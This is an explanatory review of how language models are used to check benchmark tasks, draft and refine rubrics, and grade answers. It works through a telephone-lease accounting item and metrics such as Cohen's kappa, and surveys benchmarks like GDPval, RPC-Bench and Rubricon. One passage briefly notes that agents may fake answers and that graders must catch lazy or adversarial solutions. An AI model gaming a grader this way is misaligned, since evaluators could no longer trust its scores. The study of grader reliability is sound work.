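# Using language models to check tasks and refine rubrics in benchmarks with human-written reference outputs

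## How a benchmark task is written, checked and graded

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a method of scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and to tell whether a change to a model has helped, and outsiders use the scores to judge what a model can do. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences and treated each as a task and a metric that together serve as a proxy for a wider ability. In GSM8K, for instance, the tasks are school-level word problems, the metric is whether the final answer is correct, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

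Scoring is easy when the answer is a single number, because a program can compare it with a stored answer. In that review, 81.3% of benchmarks used this kind of exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Exact matching fails on longer work, since two good memos on the same tax problem may share hardly a sentence, and no stored text will match both. Experts can read such answers, but slowly. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work products, experts compared finished deliverables side by side, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Many benchmark builders therefore use a language model as the grader. In papers published up to 2024, Bean and colleagues counted model graders in 17.1% of benchmarks and human ratings in 13.0%. Builders also use models earlier, to draft tasks, look for unclear instructions or tidy the scoring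 criteria. Researchers disagree about how much of this work should stay with human experts.

### The parts of an item

To create an item for a benchmark of open-ended work, an expert first decides what to ask, which facts and methods apply, and what counts as a right result. These decisions are the task logic. The expert then writes the task, which consists of the instruction and any files that the model under test (the candidate model) will receive. Next comes the reference output, a completed answer that the benchmark keeps as the standard for comparison. The expert uses the task and the reference output to write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails, often with weights. Other people then review the item, and as part of this review they check whether a competent person could succeed from the task as written (the clarity check). After the review, candidate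 models answer the task and a human or model grader scores their answers. Papers in this field also call a model grader an "LLM judge" or an "autograder", and some use "rubric" to mean a single criterion.

Real projects depart from this order. An expert who starts with work from a past job has the reference output before the instruction, and many benchmarks have a reference but no rubric. The expert can also have to return to the first step after a reviewer objects, since changing the instruction may make the reference wrong.

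A language model can enter at five points:

- Drafting the task. Models generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Authors wrote new items by hand in 43.3%, and many benchmarks mixed their sources.
- Checking clarity. The model reads the instruction and lists missing facts, undefined terms or rival readings.
- Writing the reference output. The builder stores a model's answer as the standard, with or without an expert's check.
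- Drafting or rewording the rubric. A model may propose criteria of its own, or it may only edit the expert's. The second job is rubric refinement, provided that the expert's meaning survives it.
- Grading the answers.

Mistakes matter more at some of these points than at others. If a model raises a pointless query about clarity and a person decides what to do with it, that person loses a few minutes. A mistake in the reference output can affect the grade of every answer to that task.

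### A worked item: the telephone lease

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) published BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with hand-written reference outputs. The questions come in pairs. In one pair, the first question asks how IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, treats short-term or low-value assets, and with what restrictions. In the follow-up, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years, starting on 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The question asks how this affects her financial statements for the year to 31 December 2023.

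The answer depends on a choice made by the lessee, the party who rents. Under the ordinary rules in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*, the lessee records an asset (the right to use the telephones) and a liability equal to the present value of the remaining payments, calculated with an interest rate. The lessee then writes the asset down over the lease and adds interest to the liability, as ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains. For cheap assets, and the standard gives telephones as an example, the lessee may instead choose a simpler treatment. This records neither the asset nor the liability and charges the payments as an expense, either evenly over the lease or on another systematic basis.

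The reference output takes the lighter route with an even charge. The arithmetic is short:

- Total payments: $3,000 + $9,000 + $9,000 = $21,000 over 24 months.
- Expense for April to December 2023: $21,000 × 9/24 = $7,875.
- Accrual: $7,875 − $3,000 = $4,875.

The accrual is the part of the 2023 expense that Abigail has not yet paid.

A clarity check could flag this item because the follow-up question does not state that Abigail has chosen the exemption. Under the AASB's *Recognition exemptions*, a lessee "may elect" it, and for low-value assets can do so one lease at a time, so someone who applied the ordinary rules would also comply with the standard. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, that person would report about $7,400 of depreciation and $630 of interest, a total of about $8,030, and would show an asset of about $12,330 and a liability of about $17,360 at the year's end. A specialist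 would probably infer that the exemption is intended, because the opening question is about it and the case supplies no interest rate, which the ordinary treatment needs. Whether a candidate model should have to make that inference is a matter of task logic. A checking model can raise the point, but the expert has to decide whether spotting the exemption is part of what the item tests, because adding the words "Abigail elects the low-value exemption" would make the item easier as well as clearer.

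The task also has two smaller problems. The question asks for "the impact" without specifying whether the answer should give figures, bookkeeping entries or both. The published reference output adds the three payments and divides by two years, but leaves out the brackets. Read literally, the sum gives $16,500 instead of the $10,500 a year that the author meant and wrote. A model could add the brackets with very little risk.

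BFF-Bench supplies a reference output for the item and no rubric. The following one is an illustration, with ten points in all:

1. States that the lease expense for 2023 is $7,875 (5 points).
2. States that the accrual at 31 December 2023 is $4,875 (3 points).
3. Explains that the telephones qualify for the low-value exemption, so that no right-of-use asset appears (2 points).

If the expert's draft of the accrual criterion had read "deals correctly with the unpaid amount", one grader might look for $4,875 and another for the $18,000 of rent still to come. Putting $4,875 in the criterion removes the ambiguity without changing what the expert meant. Other edits read just as smoothly but make the rubric less accurate. A model might change "low-value exemption" to "short-term or low-value exemption" to match the opening question. But a short-term lease under IFRS 16 lasts twelve months or less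 and Abigail's lasts twenty-four, so the new criterion would reward an answer that misclassifies the lease. Replacing the figure of $7,875 with "uses a suitable method to find the expense" would be worse, because an answer that charged a full year's $10,500 might then pass.

### Three ways to grade an answer

A model grader might have to score two answers to the lease question. Answer A gives the expense as $7,875 and cites the low-value exemption, but doesn't mention the accrual. Answer B also cites the exemption, but charges a full year's $10,500 and so arrives at an accrual of $7,500. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three scoring formats the grader could use.

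In pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers and picks the better one, which may still be poor. The order in which the answers appear can also affect the result. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model graders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A common remedy is to run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Krumdick and colleagues counted the comparison as a tie when the two runs disagreed.

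Overall scoring, which Pombal and colleagues call direct assessment, gives each answer a single mark. The mark may be a number or just "correct" or "incorrect". With numbers, one grader may give 7 out of 10 to an answer that another gives 5. BFF-Bench uses "correct" and "incorrect". Its human annotators failed an answer if any part of it was wrong, but they allowed small rounding differences and used their judgement when an answer only left something out. Under those rules B fails, and whether A passes depends on whether the annotator considers the accrual crucial. Krumdick and colleagues also told both annotators and model graders to treat the reference output as correct, so an answer that followed the ordinary lease rules and reported $8,030 would fail, even though the standard permits it.

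In criterion-by-criterion grading, the grader gives a separate verdict on each line of the rubric, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. On the illustrative rubric, A earns 7 out of 10 and B earns 2, and the verdicts show where each gained or lost points. The grader may receive the criteria one at a time or all at once. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria across 5,000 items and does not show the grader their weights. Some of its criteria are negative, so an answer that meets them loses points; a negative criterion for the lease might read "treats the two-year lease as short-term". Grades in this format depend heavily on how well the criteria are written. The $8,030 answer would score nothing on all three lease criteria, and a grader that applied them faithfully could not record that the answer was defensible.

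### Measuring how well a grader does

Builders who use a model grader usually have experts grade a sample of the same answers and then compare the two sets of verdicts. The table gives invented results for 100 verdicts, each on a single criterion.

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Expert: not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

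Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the two agree, here 76 + 10 out of 100, or 86%. This makes the grader look better than it is, because a program that marked every criterion as met without reading anything would reach 80%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each party says "met",

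κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

In the table, p_e is 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.716, so kappa is 0.144 / 0.284, or 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that always says "met" would get 0. The chance level also depends on the number of labels. *Rating Roulette*, a study of how consistently model graders repeat their own verdicts, gives it as 50% for two equally common labels and 33% for three, so graders with the same raw agreement on different benchmarks may not be equally skilled.

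Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In the table, D_o is 0.14. Pooling all 200 verdicts (166 "met", 34 "not met") and drawing pairs at random gives a D_e of 0.284, so alpha is 0.506, slightly below kappa's 0.507. Alpha is more useful where kappa does not fit, such as with several graders, missing verdicts or graded scales, where it can treat a 4 against an expert's 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against the same 5. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses alpha to compare repeated runs of one grader.

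Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. On MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark with human preference verdicts, Norman and colleagues found that a grader with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. The correction for chance explains only part of that drop, because with three equally common labels it would lower 85% to about 0.78. The raw figure also leaves out comparisons that people called ties.

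Kappa can also mislead when one label dominates, because it can be low even when the expert and grader agree on almost every judgment. Suppose that in 100 judgments both say "met" 94 times and "not met" once. They disagree on the other five, with only the grader saying "met" in three and only the expert in two. Raw agreement is 95%, but kappa is 0.26. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected measures.

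Two further measures treat the expert's verdict as the truth and show which way the grader errs. The true positive rate is the share of met criteria that the grader marks as met, which in the table is 76 of 80, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the grader marks as met, which is 10 of 20, or 50%. The grader therefore misses half of all failures, even though its raw agreement with the expert is 86%.

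Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing graders by their true and false positive rates, because neither rate depends on how common each label is in the sample. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 answers broke a rule. One grader caught 63 of them and wrongly flagged 133 other answers, while a second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second grader has the higher raw accuracy, 90% against 85%, but the first has the larger difference between its true and false positive rates, 0.61 against 0.49. They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known, which is fair. But where two experts would mark the same answer differently, the agreement between them is still worth measuring, since it shows how much agreement anyone can expect of a model.

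The same two rates fix what happens to a benchmark score. If a candidate model truly meets a share x of its criteria, then the share the grader reports is, on average,

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x).

The grader in the table scores a candidate that meets 80% of criteria at 86%, and one that meets 60% at 77%. It raises the weaker candidate's score more, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 9.

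## The case for models that advise and experts who decide

Comparing a grader with experts is informative only if the task, reference output and rubric are sound. If a model has changed the meaning of one of these unnoticed, the expert and the grader can agree closely on the wrong standard. Many benchmark builders therefore separate checking from writing. They use models to check every draft for possible faults, since this costs little and the thousandth draft gets the same scrutiny as the first. Experts write the task and the reference output, decide what counts as a correct result, and take responsibility for it.

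Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, argues for this from experience with Terminal Bench, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks for AI agents. He considers AI "really good at reviewing tasks" but wants authors to write instructions by hand or edit a model's suggestions heavily. He writes that tasks get worse when an author also uses a model to answer the model's feedback. An author who agrees with every suggestion ends up "hill climbing toward a hard task that is too artificial".

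Bercovich's main reason is that some feedback only tidies a task, for example by completing its metadata or tightening its instruction, while other feedback concerns whether the underlying problem is sound, and that takes someone who knows the subject. An earlier generation of Terminal Bench assigned reviewers at random. They had built tasks themselves and could point out what to clean up, but Bercovich now thinks the random assignment was a mistake, because tidying does not rescue a bad idea. He wants reviewers who could solve the task and have made a task before. Models fail most of the tasks in a frontier benchmark, so a model reviewer usually won't meet the first requirement. It can still flag a missing file or an undefined term, but it can also raise silly objections. One model flagged an instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was shorter than three metres.

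Bercovich doesn't think subject expertise is enough either. A domain expert is good at finding problems but can rarely certify a task, because that also requires foreseeing the many ways an agent might reach the answer or fake it. Some tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours combined. When a reviewer calls a task underspecified and the author replies that the point is standard in the field, Bercovich asks the author to cite an authoritative source. In the telephone lease task, the author could cite IFRS 16 to show that the exemption covers telephones, but not that Abigail had chosen it. Bercovich's rule would therefore settle the first point in the author's favour and the second in the reviewer's.

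Builders want models involved because experts are expensive. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), calls human experts' domain knowledge "irreplaceable" and the cost of using them "prohibitive". HealthBench had 262 physicians write its criteria, about 185 each. In GDPval, an expert grader spent an average of 109 minutes on a model's deliverable, time that Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. A model that catches a missing attachment before an expert opens the file saves some of that money without changing the standard.

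### Screening and review in GDPval

GDPval is the largest well-documented example of this division. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation and an average of 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten went on to contribute tasks. Each expert wrote a request based on real work, often with files attached, and supplied the deliverable that answered it. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.

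OpenAI's models then screened every submission. They flagged tasks that did not belong to the stated occupation, that people would not do mainly on a computer, or that looked too simple (about five minutes of work), and noted missing reference files or deliverables. These checks covered whether a submission met the project's rules, not the quality of the deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues told the experts to treat the feedback as a suggestion because models make mistakes. The experts kept final responsibility for accuracy and completeness, and the models did not change any tasks themselves.

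Human review had at least three stages:

1. A generalist confirmed that the task met the project's requirements.
2. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative, and whether another member of the occupation could complete it with the context provided.
3. A third expert gave feedback and worked with the author until the task reached the required standard.

In the second stage, a person checked each task for clarity. Each task received five human reviews on average, or about 6,600 for the full set. Most reviewers had also written tasks. The research team read all the tasks to find the people who consistently wrote good ones, trained them as reviewers, and kept checking samples of what they approved. According to *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the task writers also produced detailed rubrics, but only to guide the side-by-side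 comparisons. OpenAI offers its automated grader as an experimental substitute for the experts.

The experts who graded the answers also rated how well each task was specified. They called about 89% of tasks well specified, 8.4% underspecified and 2.3% overspecified. That is a good result for long professional tasks, although it still leaves roughly 110 underspecified tasks after all those reviews. It is weak evidence about the models' contribution, because there was no comparison set of unscreened tasks. The graders also had finished deliverables in front of them, and seeing how others answered a request can make it look clearer.

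Patwardhan and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why an expert should decide how much a task explains. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Some employers would want to test that skill, so a missing detail, like Abigail's choice in the lease item, may be part of what the task tests.

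### Rewording what people have said

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPC-Bench*, let models write much more of the text. Their benchmark tests how well models understand research papers, and its raw material is public peer review, in which reviewers question a computer-science paper and its authors reply. The substance of both question and answer therefore comes from people. Models had three jobs, which the paper calls auxiliary roles:

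- GPT-4o split each discussion into separate pairs of comment and response.
- GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 each rewrote the pairs as questions with answers, or as claims to judge true or false.
- GLM-4-Plus filtered out items that no one could answer from the paper, such as a promise to add a section later.

An annotator then looked at the original pair and both rewrites, with the models' names hidden and the order randomised. The annotator chose the better version or, if both were inadequate, wrote a new one. A reviewer could send the work back. Annotators and reviewers removed another 8.87% of items during this stage. Only the 15,682 validation and test items went through this stage, and the 45,651 training items stayed as the models had written them.

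Chen and colleagues report where the final wording came from:

| | GLM-4-Plus | DeepSeek-V3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 29.2% | 52.2% | 18.7% |
| Answer | 12.0% | 22.5% | 65.5% |

"Auxiliary" is a fair description for the answers but fits the questions less well, because a question's wording determines what a good answer has to cover. One published question is about how WizardLM, a method that produces training data by having a model "evolve" simple instructions into harder ones, deals with instructions "not included in the evolved set". This wording can be read in two ways. According to the reference output, the method generates entirely new instructions to widen its coverage. GPT-5 interpreted the question as mainly about instructions that had failed to evolve, and explained that these go back into the pool and remain in the final training data.

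Human control of the answers did not remove every error either. Another item asks what happens when a method leaves out a weight threshold. The reference output lists three tasks with notable declines, "with an average decrease of 1.2%". GPT-5's answer gives the drops for those tasks as 15.2, 4.6 and 7.3 points, and the drop in the average over the whole test suite as 34.7 to 33.5. The 1.2 comes from that suite-wide average, but the reference output reads as if it described the three tasks. A grader relying on it could mark down GPT-5's more exact answer. The confusion may have come from the original paper, a model's rewrite or an annotator, but in each case it passed human review.

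### Extracting from a human reference

In *ExpertLongBench* (2025), Ruan, Nair and colleagues gave a model a narrower role in building the standard. The benchmark covers 11 kinds of professional writing, including legal case summaries and clinical notes, with 1,050 items and human-written reference outputs. All items of the same kind share one rubric. Experts developed six of the rubrics, and the other five are refined versions of established evaluation protocols. The rubric for legal case summaries took more than ten hours of expert effort and has 26 entries, including the cause of action and the remedy sought.

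For most kinds of writing, GPT-4o then went through the reference output once for each entry in the rubric. It pulled out everything relevant, or returned "N/A" if there was nothing. The result is a checklist filled in from the human text. Qwen2.5-72B, a cheaper model, fills in the same checklist from the candidate model's answer, and the two checklists are the basis for the grade. For each entry, GPT-4o judges whether the content of one contains the content of the other:

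- Recall is the share of entries for which the answer contains what the reference says.
- Precision is the share of entries for which the reference contains what the answer says.
- The score for an item, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-4o is therefore both an extractor and a grader here, and it is also one of the 11 candidate models. The justification for using a single grader is that its verdicts closely matched those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.89. These kappas measure agreement between two models, which can share a mistake that an expert would catch.

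Extraction can change the standard that answers are graded against. Suppose that the lease's reference output said "$7,875, because the telephones qualify for the low-value exemption". If an extractor recorded only the figure, a candidate could get full credit without giving the reason. An extractor could also add a requirement that no expert had chosen, by calculating an accrual that the reference never stated. In human and model checks of the legal summaries and clinical notes, GPT-4o's extractions scored above 90% for faithfulness and coverage. If one entry in ten were missing, a legal checklist would lose two or three of its 26 entries. An answer that correctly included a missing fact would then lose precision, because the extracted reference would contain nothing to match it.

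The risks differ from step to step, as the following comparison shows.

| Model's job | What it could add | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Screening a draft | Detail that the expert had left out on purpose | An unusual but realistic task, if the expert gives way |
| Splitting a discussion | A link between a comment and a reply to something else | Earlier remarks that made the comment clear |
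| Rewording a question or answer | A second reading that nobody intended | A condition, or what a number refers to |
| Filtering items | Nothing | Good items that look unanswerable |
| Extracting from a reference | An inference that the reference never drew | A fact stated in an unexpected place |

Reviewers can catch additions more easily than losses because only additions appear on the page. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem for rewording by showing annotators and reviewers the original exchange next to the new version. That doesn't help with filtering, which happened before the annotators saw anything. To find out what a filter throws away, a benchmark builder has to have an expert review a sample of the rejected items.

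### Where newer benchmarks draw the line

In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) argues that domain experts should author "and/or" specify the tasks. Under this wording, an expert could settle the task logic while someone else, or a model, drafts the text. Steunebrink also sorts rubric criteria along four independent axes: "Criterion Origin", the surface a criterion evaluates, the mechanism that verifies it and the way it is scored. Separating origin from verification is useful because people often confuse the two. An expert can write a criterion that a model grader applies, and a model can propose one that a program checks.

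In addition to authorship, Steunebrink relies on pilot tests with human judges and on "control submissions", answers whose proper treatment the builder knows in advance. One of the paper's examples is *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), for which Pigott collected 100 software tasks from practising engineers, each with a sealed reference solution. Before release, the reference had to earn full marks, and both the untouched code and a change with no effect had to earn zero. Nearly half of the tasks also have alternative, lazy or adversarial solutions that the grader must classify correctly. The lease item could have similar controls. The expert would decide what the $8,030 answer deserves, run it through the grader, and revise the rubric if the score differed. Such tests catch some errors that a tired reviewer would miss.

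Other recent benchmarks explicitly state how they divide the work between models and experts, but they divide it differently. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), more than 50 professionals wrote tasks and checklists based on their own work and authentic files. A review agent audited each draft against a guide that human experts had written and refined. People did the final review of the 120 released tasks, but they saw only drafts that the agent had rated "Accept" or higher. The agent had more power than GDPval's screening models because a low rating held a task back. An expert with a sound but unusual task presumably had to change it until the agent accepted it.

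In *CXBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in regulated industries, models drafted the tasks and grading specifications from cards that set out the rules. The human authors had translated the requirements into grading criteria, and they state that they "remain responsible for regulatory interpretation". However, leaving decisions to experts protects a benchmark only if they are experts in the matter being decided. The three people who reviewed each translation were senior software engineers, who would know how to build such a system but not necessarily what a regulator would accept.

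*JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of front-end programming, nearly reverses the roles. GPT-5.6 Sol reformulated scenarios from interviews with engineers and analysts at the retailer JD.com, and two human reviewers independently confirmed that every scored requirement followed unambiguously from the specification.

Benchmark builders have been more willing to use models for grading than for writing. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated evaluation resources between January 2022 and August 2026. Scoring by models grew in both agent and non-agent benchmarks, while model-generated materials showed no comparable sustained increase. This pattern would fit a belief among builders that the standard should come from people, but the high cost of human grading would also produce it.

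### When experts accept most suggestions

The suggestion-only rule gives experts the right to refuse a model's advice, but it can't make them use that right. An expert who has already checked forty tasks that day may accept the next suggestion because challenging it takes effort. First proposals also influence later judgement, an effect called anchoring. An expert who starts from a model's draft may correct its mistakes but never think of the quite different question they would have written from scratch.

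Working conditions can make annotators more likely to accept a model's version. In RPC-Bench, Chen and colleagues limited annotators to 80 items a day to put quality before speed. At the reported five to six minutes per item, reaching that limit still takes between six hours forty minutes and eight hours of close reading. Annotators earned one dollar for each successful item, whether they picked a model's version or wrote their own. Picking is faster, so they could earn more per hour that way, although a reviewer could return careless work.

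Patwardhan and colleagues do not report how often GDPval's experts followed the models' suggestions, or whether the later reviewers saw them. RPC-Bench's figures on the source of its questions and answers come closer to an acceptance rate. Its annotators kept a model's wording for 81% of questions but only 34% of answers, which suggests they did not simply approve whatever they were shown. However, they saw two model drafts before writing anything, so the drafts may have influenced even the answers counted as human.

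*OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, gives a rougher indication. Its 71 experts reviewed 32,274 rubric criteria and recommended 3,842 edits, removals, merges and splits, about one for every eight criteria. The low rate could mean that the criteria were good or that the reviewers were lenient.

An acceptance rate alone can't separate those two explanations. Let p be the share of suggestions that are right, a the rate at which experts accept right ones, and b the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate is then

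A = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose 85% of suggestions are right. Careful experts who accept 95% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones accept 81% overall. Inattentive experts who accept 81% of suggestions, whether right or wrong, have the same overall acceptance rate. But about 0.4% of the suggestions the careful experts accept are wrong, compared with 15% for the inattentive experts.

A builder can measure b, the number that matters, by planting suggestions known to be wrong and counting how many the experts accept. If they accepted 5 out of 50, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. To test for anchoring, the builder could ask some experts to record their own objections before seeing the model's, then compare their final tasks with those of experts who saw the model's comments first.

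Extra reviewers help less if they all see the same advice. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of letting a particular wrong suggestion through, five who judge independently would all miss it about once in 400 cases. If the model's comment sways all five in the same way, the chance that they all miss it stays close to 30%. Hiding the model's comments from at least one later reviewer would take almost no effort.

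An expert who accepts needless requests for clarity can also weaken a task gradually, because each request adds a sentence and a few such sentences can give away what the task was meant to test. Bercovich has seen this happen to many Terminal Bench submissions, which their authors revised to satisfy an AI review or a human reviewer until they met every item on the checklist but had become artificial. His evidence is experience rather than measurement, but the suggestion-only rule does not prevent this failure, since the author agrees to every change.

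## The cases for giving models more of the work, or less

If an expert accepts every suggestion a model makes, the model is in effect the author of the task. Because of this risk, some people would let models write the drafts openly and have experts spend their time editing. Others would keep models out of the standard by having experts write the criteria and experts or code give the verdicts.

### Generating a whole benchmark

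The case for giving models more of the work starts with speed and cost. Companies release models faster than experts can write tests for them, and a firm with an unusual need may find that no suitable benchmark exists. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, built BenchMaker, a program that needs only a description of an ability and a question format. By default a small model, GPT-4o mini, does all the work:

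1. It lists attributes that the questions could have and ways of making a question harder.
2. It drafts several candidate questions from a sample of these, with the hardest questions so far as examples. It checks the question, the reasoning and the answer as it writes each one, and starts again if it finds a mistake. BenchMaker keeps the candidate that adds the most variety.
3. It answers the finished question several times. The share of attempts that disagree with the stored answer becomes the question's difficulty rating.
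4. If its most common answer differs from the stored one, it compares the two lines of reasoning and keeps the one it judges better.

A model's attempts at a question are a better guide to its difficulty than the model's opinion of it. On language-understanding questions, the model's stated ratings correlated at only 0.089 with how often other models failed, compared with 0.415 for ratings based on its own attempts.

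Each item costs about half a cent and takes 23 seconds. On the language-understanding test, 21 models' scores correlated at 0.969 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that people checked and annotated. The generated questions were harder and stayed closer to the subject, but their stored answers were slightly less accurate. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version on 12 models and reported results at least comparable to human benchmarks on every measure, a claim that the later version drops.

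The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because two tests that both separate weak models from strong ones will correlate highly even if they disagree about which of the best two is better. The check on stored answers catches only mistakes that the model makes inconsistently, so it misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Every question in these experiments also had one right answer. BenchMaker has not been tested on tasks like a memo or the lease question, where much of the expert's work is deciding what counts as right.

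### Drafting rubrics for experts to edit

For open-ended work, a more modest proposal is that a model drafts the rubric and an expert edits it. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a pipeline that tries to make the draft as good as possible before anyone reads it. The pipeline starts from sample answers to the task, some from a stronger model and some from a weaker one. In the main experiments these were five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B. A model grader marks the samples on each proposed criterion c, which gives the criterion's "strong–weak edge":

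e(c) = share of strong-model answers that meet c − share of weak-model answers that meet c.

The pipeline then works in three stages:

- **Select.** A model writes five draft rubrics, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest average edge.
- **Add.** The pipeline takes useful criteria from the rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers each explicit requirement of the task. A model also writes deliberately bad answers, to find faults that the rubric misses, and an answer meant to meet every criterion, to find what a good answer would still need.
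- **Prune.** The pipeline removes any criterion whose edge is below −0.10, or that an evasive or weak answer could meet.

Adding and pruning can then start again. To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues took eight fresh answers per task, mostly from newer models, and ranked them once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Rubrics from a single draft averaged 0.359 over four benchmarks. One round of adding and pruning raised this to 0.408, and a second raised it to 0.428. The best rival method reached 0.393. On RubricBench, which uses human preferences between pairs of answers, Rubricon led the next-best method by only half a percentage point.

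A correlation of 0.428 is modest. With eight answers and no ties, an answer's position differs between the two rankings by about 2.4 places (root mean square), compared with 3.2 places for two random orders. But two experts' rubrics might not agree very well either. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked three developers at Google to write separate rubrics for the same five software bugs. Each developer then judged 52 attempted fixes (patches) twice, once with their own rubric and once with a colleague's. Each developer's two sets of verdicts agreed with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, while two developers using the same rubric agreed with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84. A decent draft rubric that everyone uses may therefore produce more consistent grades than having each expert use their own.

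The strong–weak edge is also flawed because it treats the stronger model's habits as a guide to quality. Suppose an expert wants the lease answer in under 100 words, and GPT-5.1 exceeds that limit more often than Llama does. Rubricon would remove the criterion. The more criteria it removes for this reason, the more the rubric measures resemblance to GPT-5.1. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the refined rubric.

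For each of 50 bugs, Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric from the bug report and the correct fix, then had one developer edit the draft and another check the edits. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, but the median change was 14% of the draft's length, and no draft needed a complete rewrite. They deleted material from 39 rubrics, reworded 14 and added something to 3. In 31 rubrics they removed needless demands, such as extra tests or comments. Ten drafts fitted the reference fix so closely that they would have rejected other valid fixes, and nine contained factual errors.

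Advocates of model drafting can reasonably argue that cutting is easier than writing, although Shi and colleagues had not yet timed either. The three additions are harder to interpret, because the drafts may have been nearly complete or the developers may have overlooked what was missing.

A model grader then applied both versions of the rubrics to 115 patches. Three developers had already agreed on the correct verdicts. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

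| | Draft rubrics | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with the developers' verdicts | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Valid patches accepted, out of 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Invalid patches accepted, out of 71 | 19 | 22 |

The edits helped mostly by stopping the grader from rejecting good patches that differed from the reference. The grader did not get better at catching bad patches, and its false positive rate rose from 27% to 31%. Part of the rise in kappa also came from the study's design, because the developers used the edited rubrics when they decided the correct verdicts.

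*OfficeTown* applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its tasks come from simulated organisations in which models play the staff. A model drafted the rubrics from the tasks and their files, and the drafts went through a separate model review for errors and gaps. The 71 experts then examined 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria, or about 455 criteria per expert. They worked within their own fields, and in 98.9% of the recorded cases they called themselves familiar or very familiar with the work.

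The published benchmark is much smaller, with 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. Experts gave feedback on 394 of those tasks, and only a model reviewed the other 12. After the expert review, the team continued to adapt tasks and rubrics, and used trial runs by several models to help choose which tasks and criteria to keep. No expert reviewed the final version. The average rubric went from about 31 criteria per candidate task to 12 per published task, so the rubrics that experts approved or corrected were quite different from the ones now used to grade models. A second expert review would have covered only 15% as many criteria as the first.

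### Four replies to the charge of circularity

If a model writes the tasks and the reference outputs, related models may score well simply because they tend to give similar answers. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, for example, had GPT-5 Mini write 57,750 engineering questions with reference outputs. Seven candidate models answered a tenth of the questions, and three model graders scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the reference. GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30. Naser and colleagues leave expert checks of the references to future work, but they offer four reasons to trust the results without such checks.

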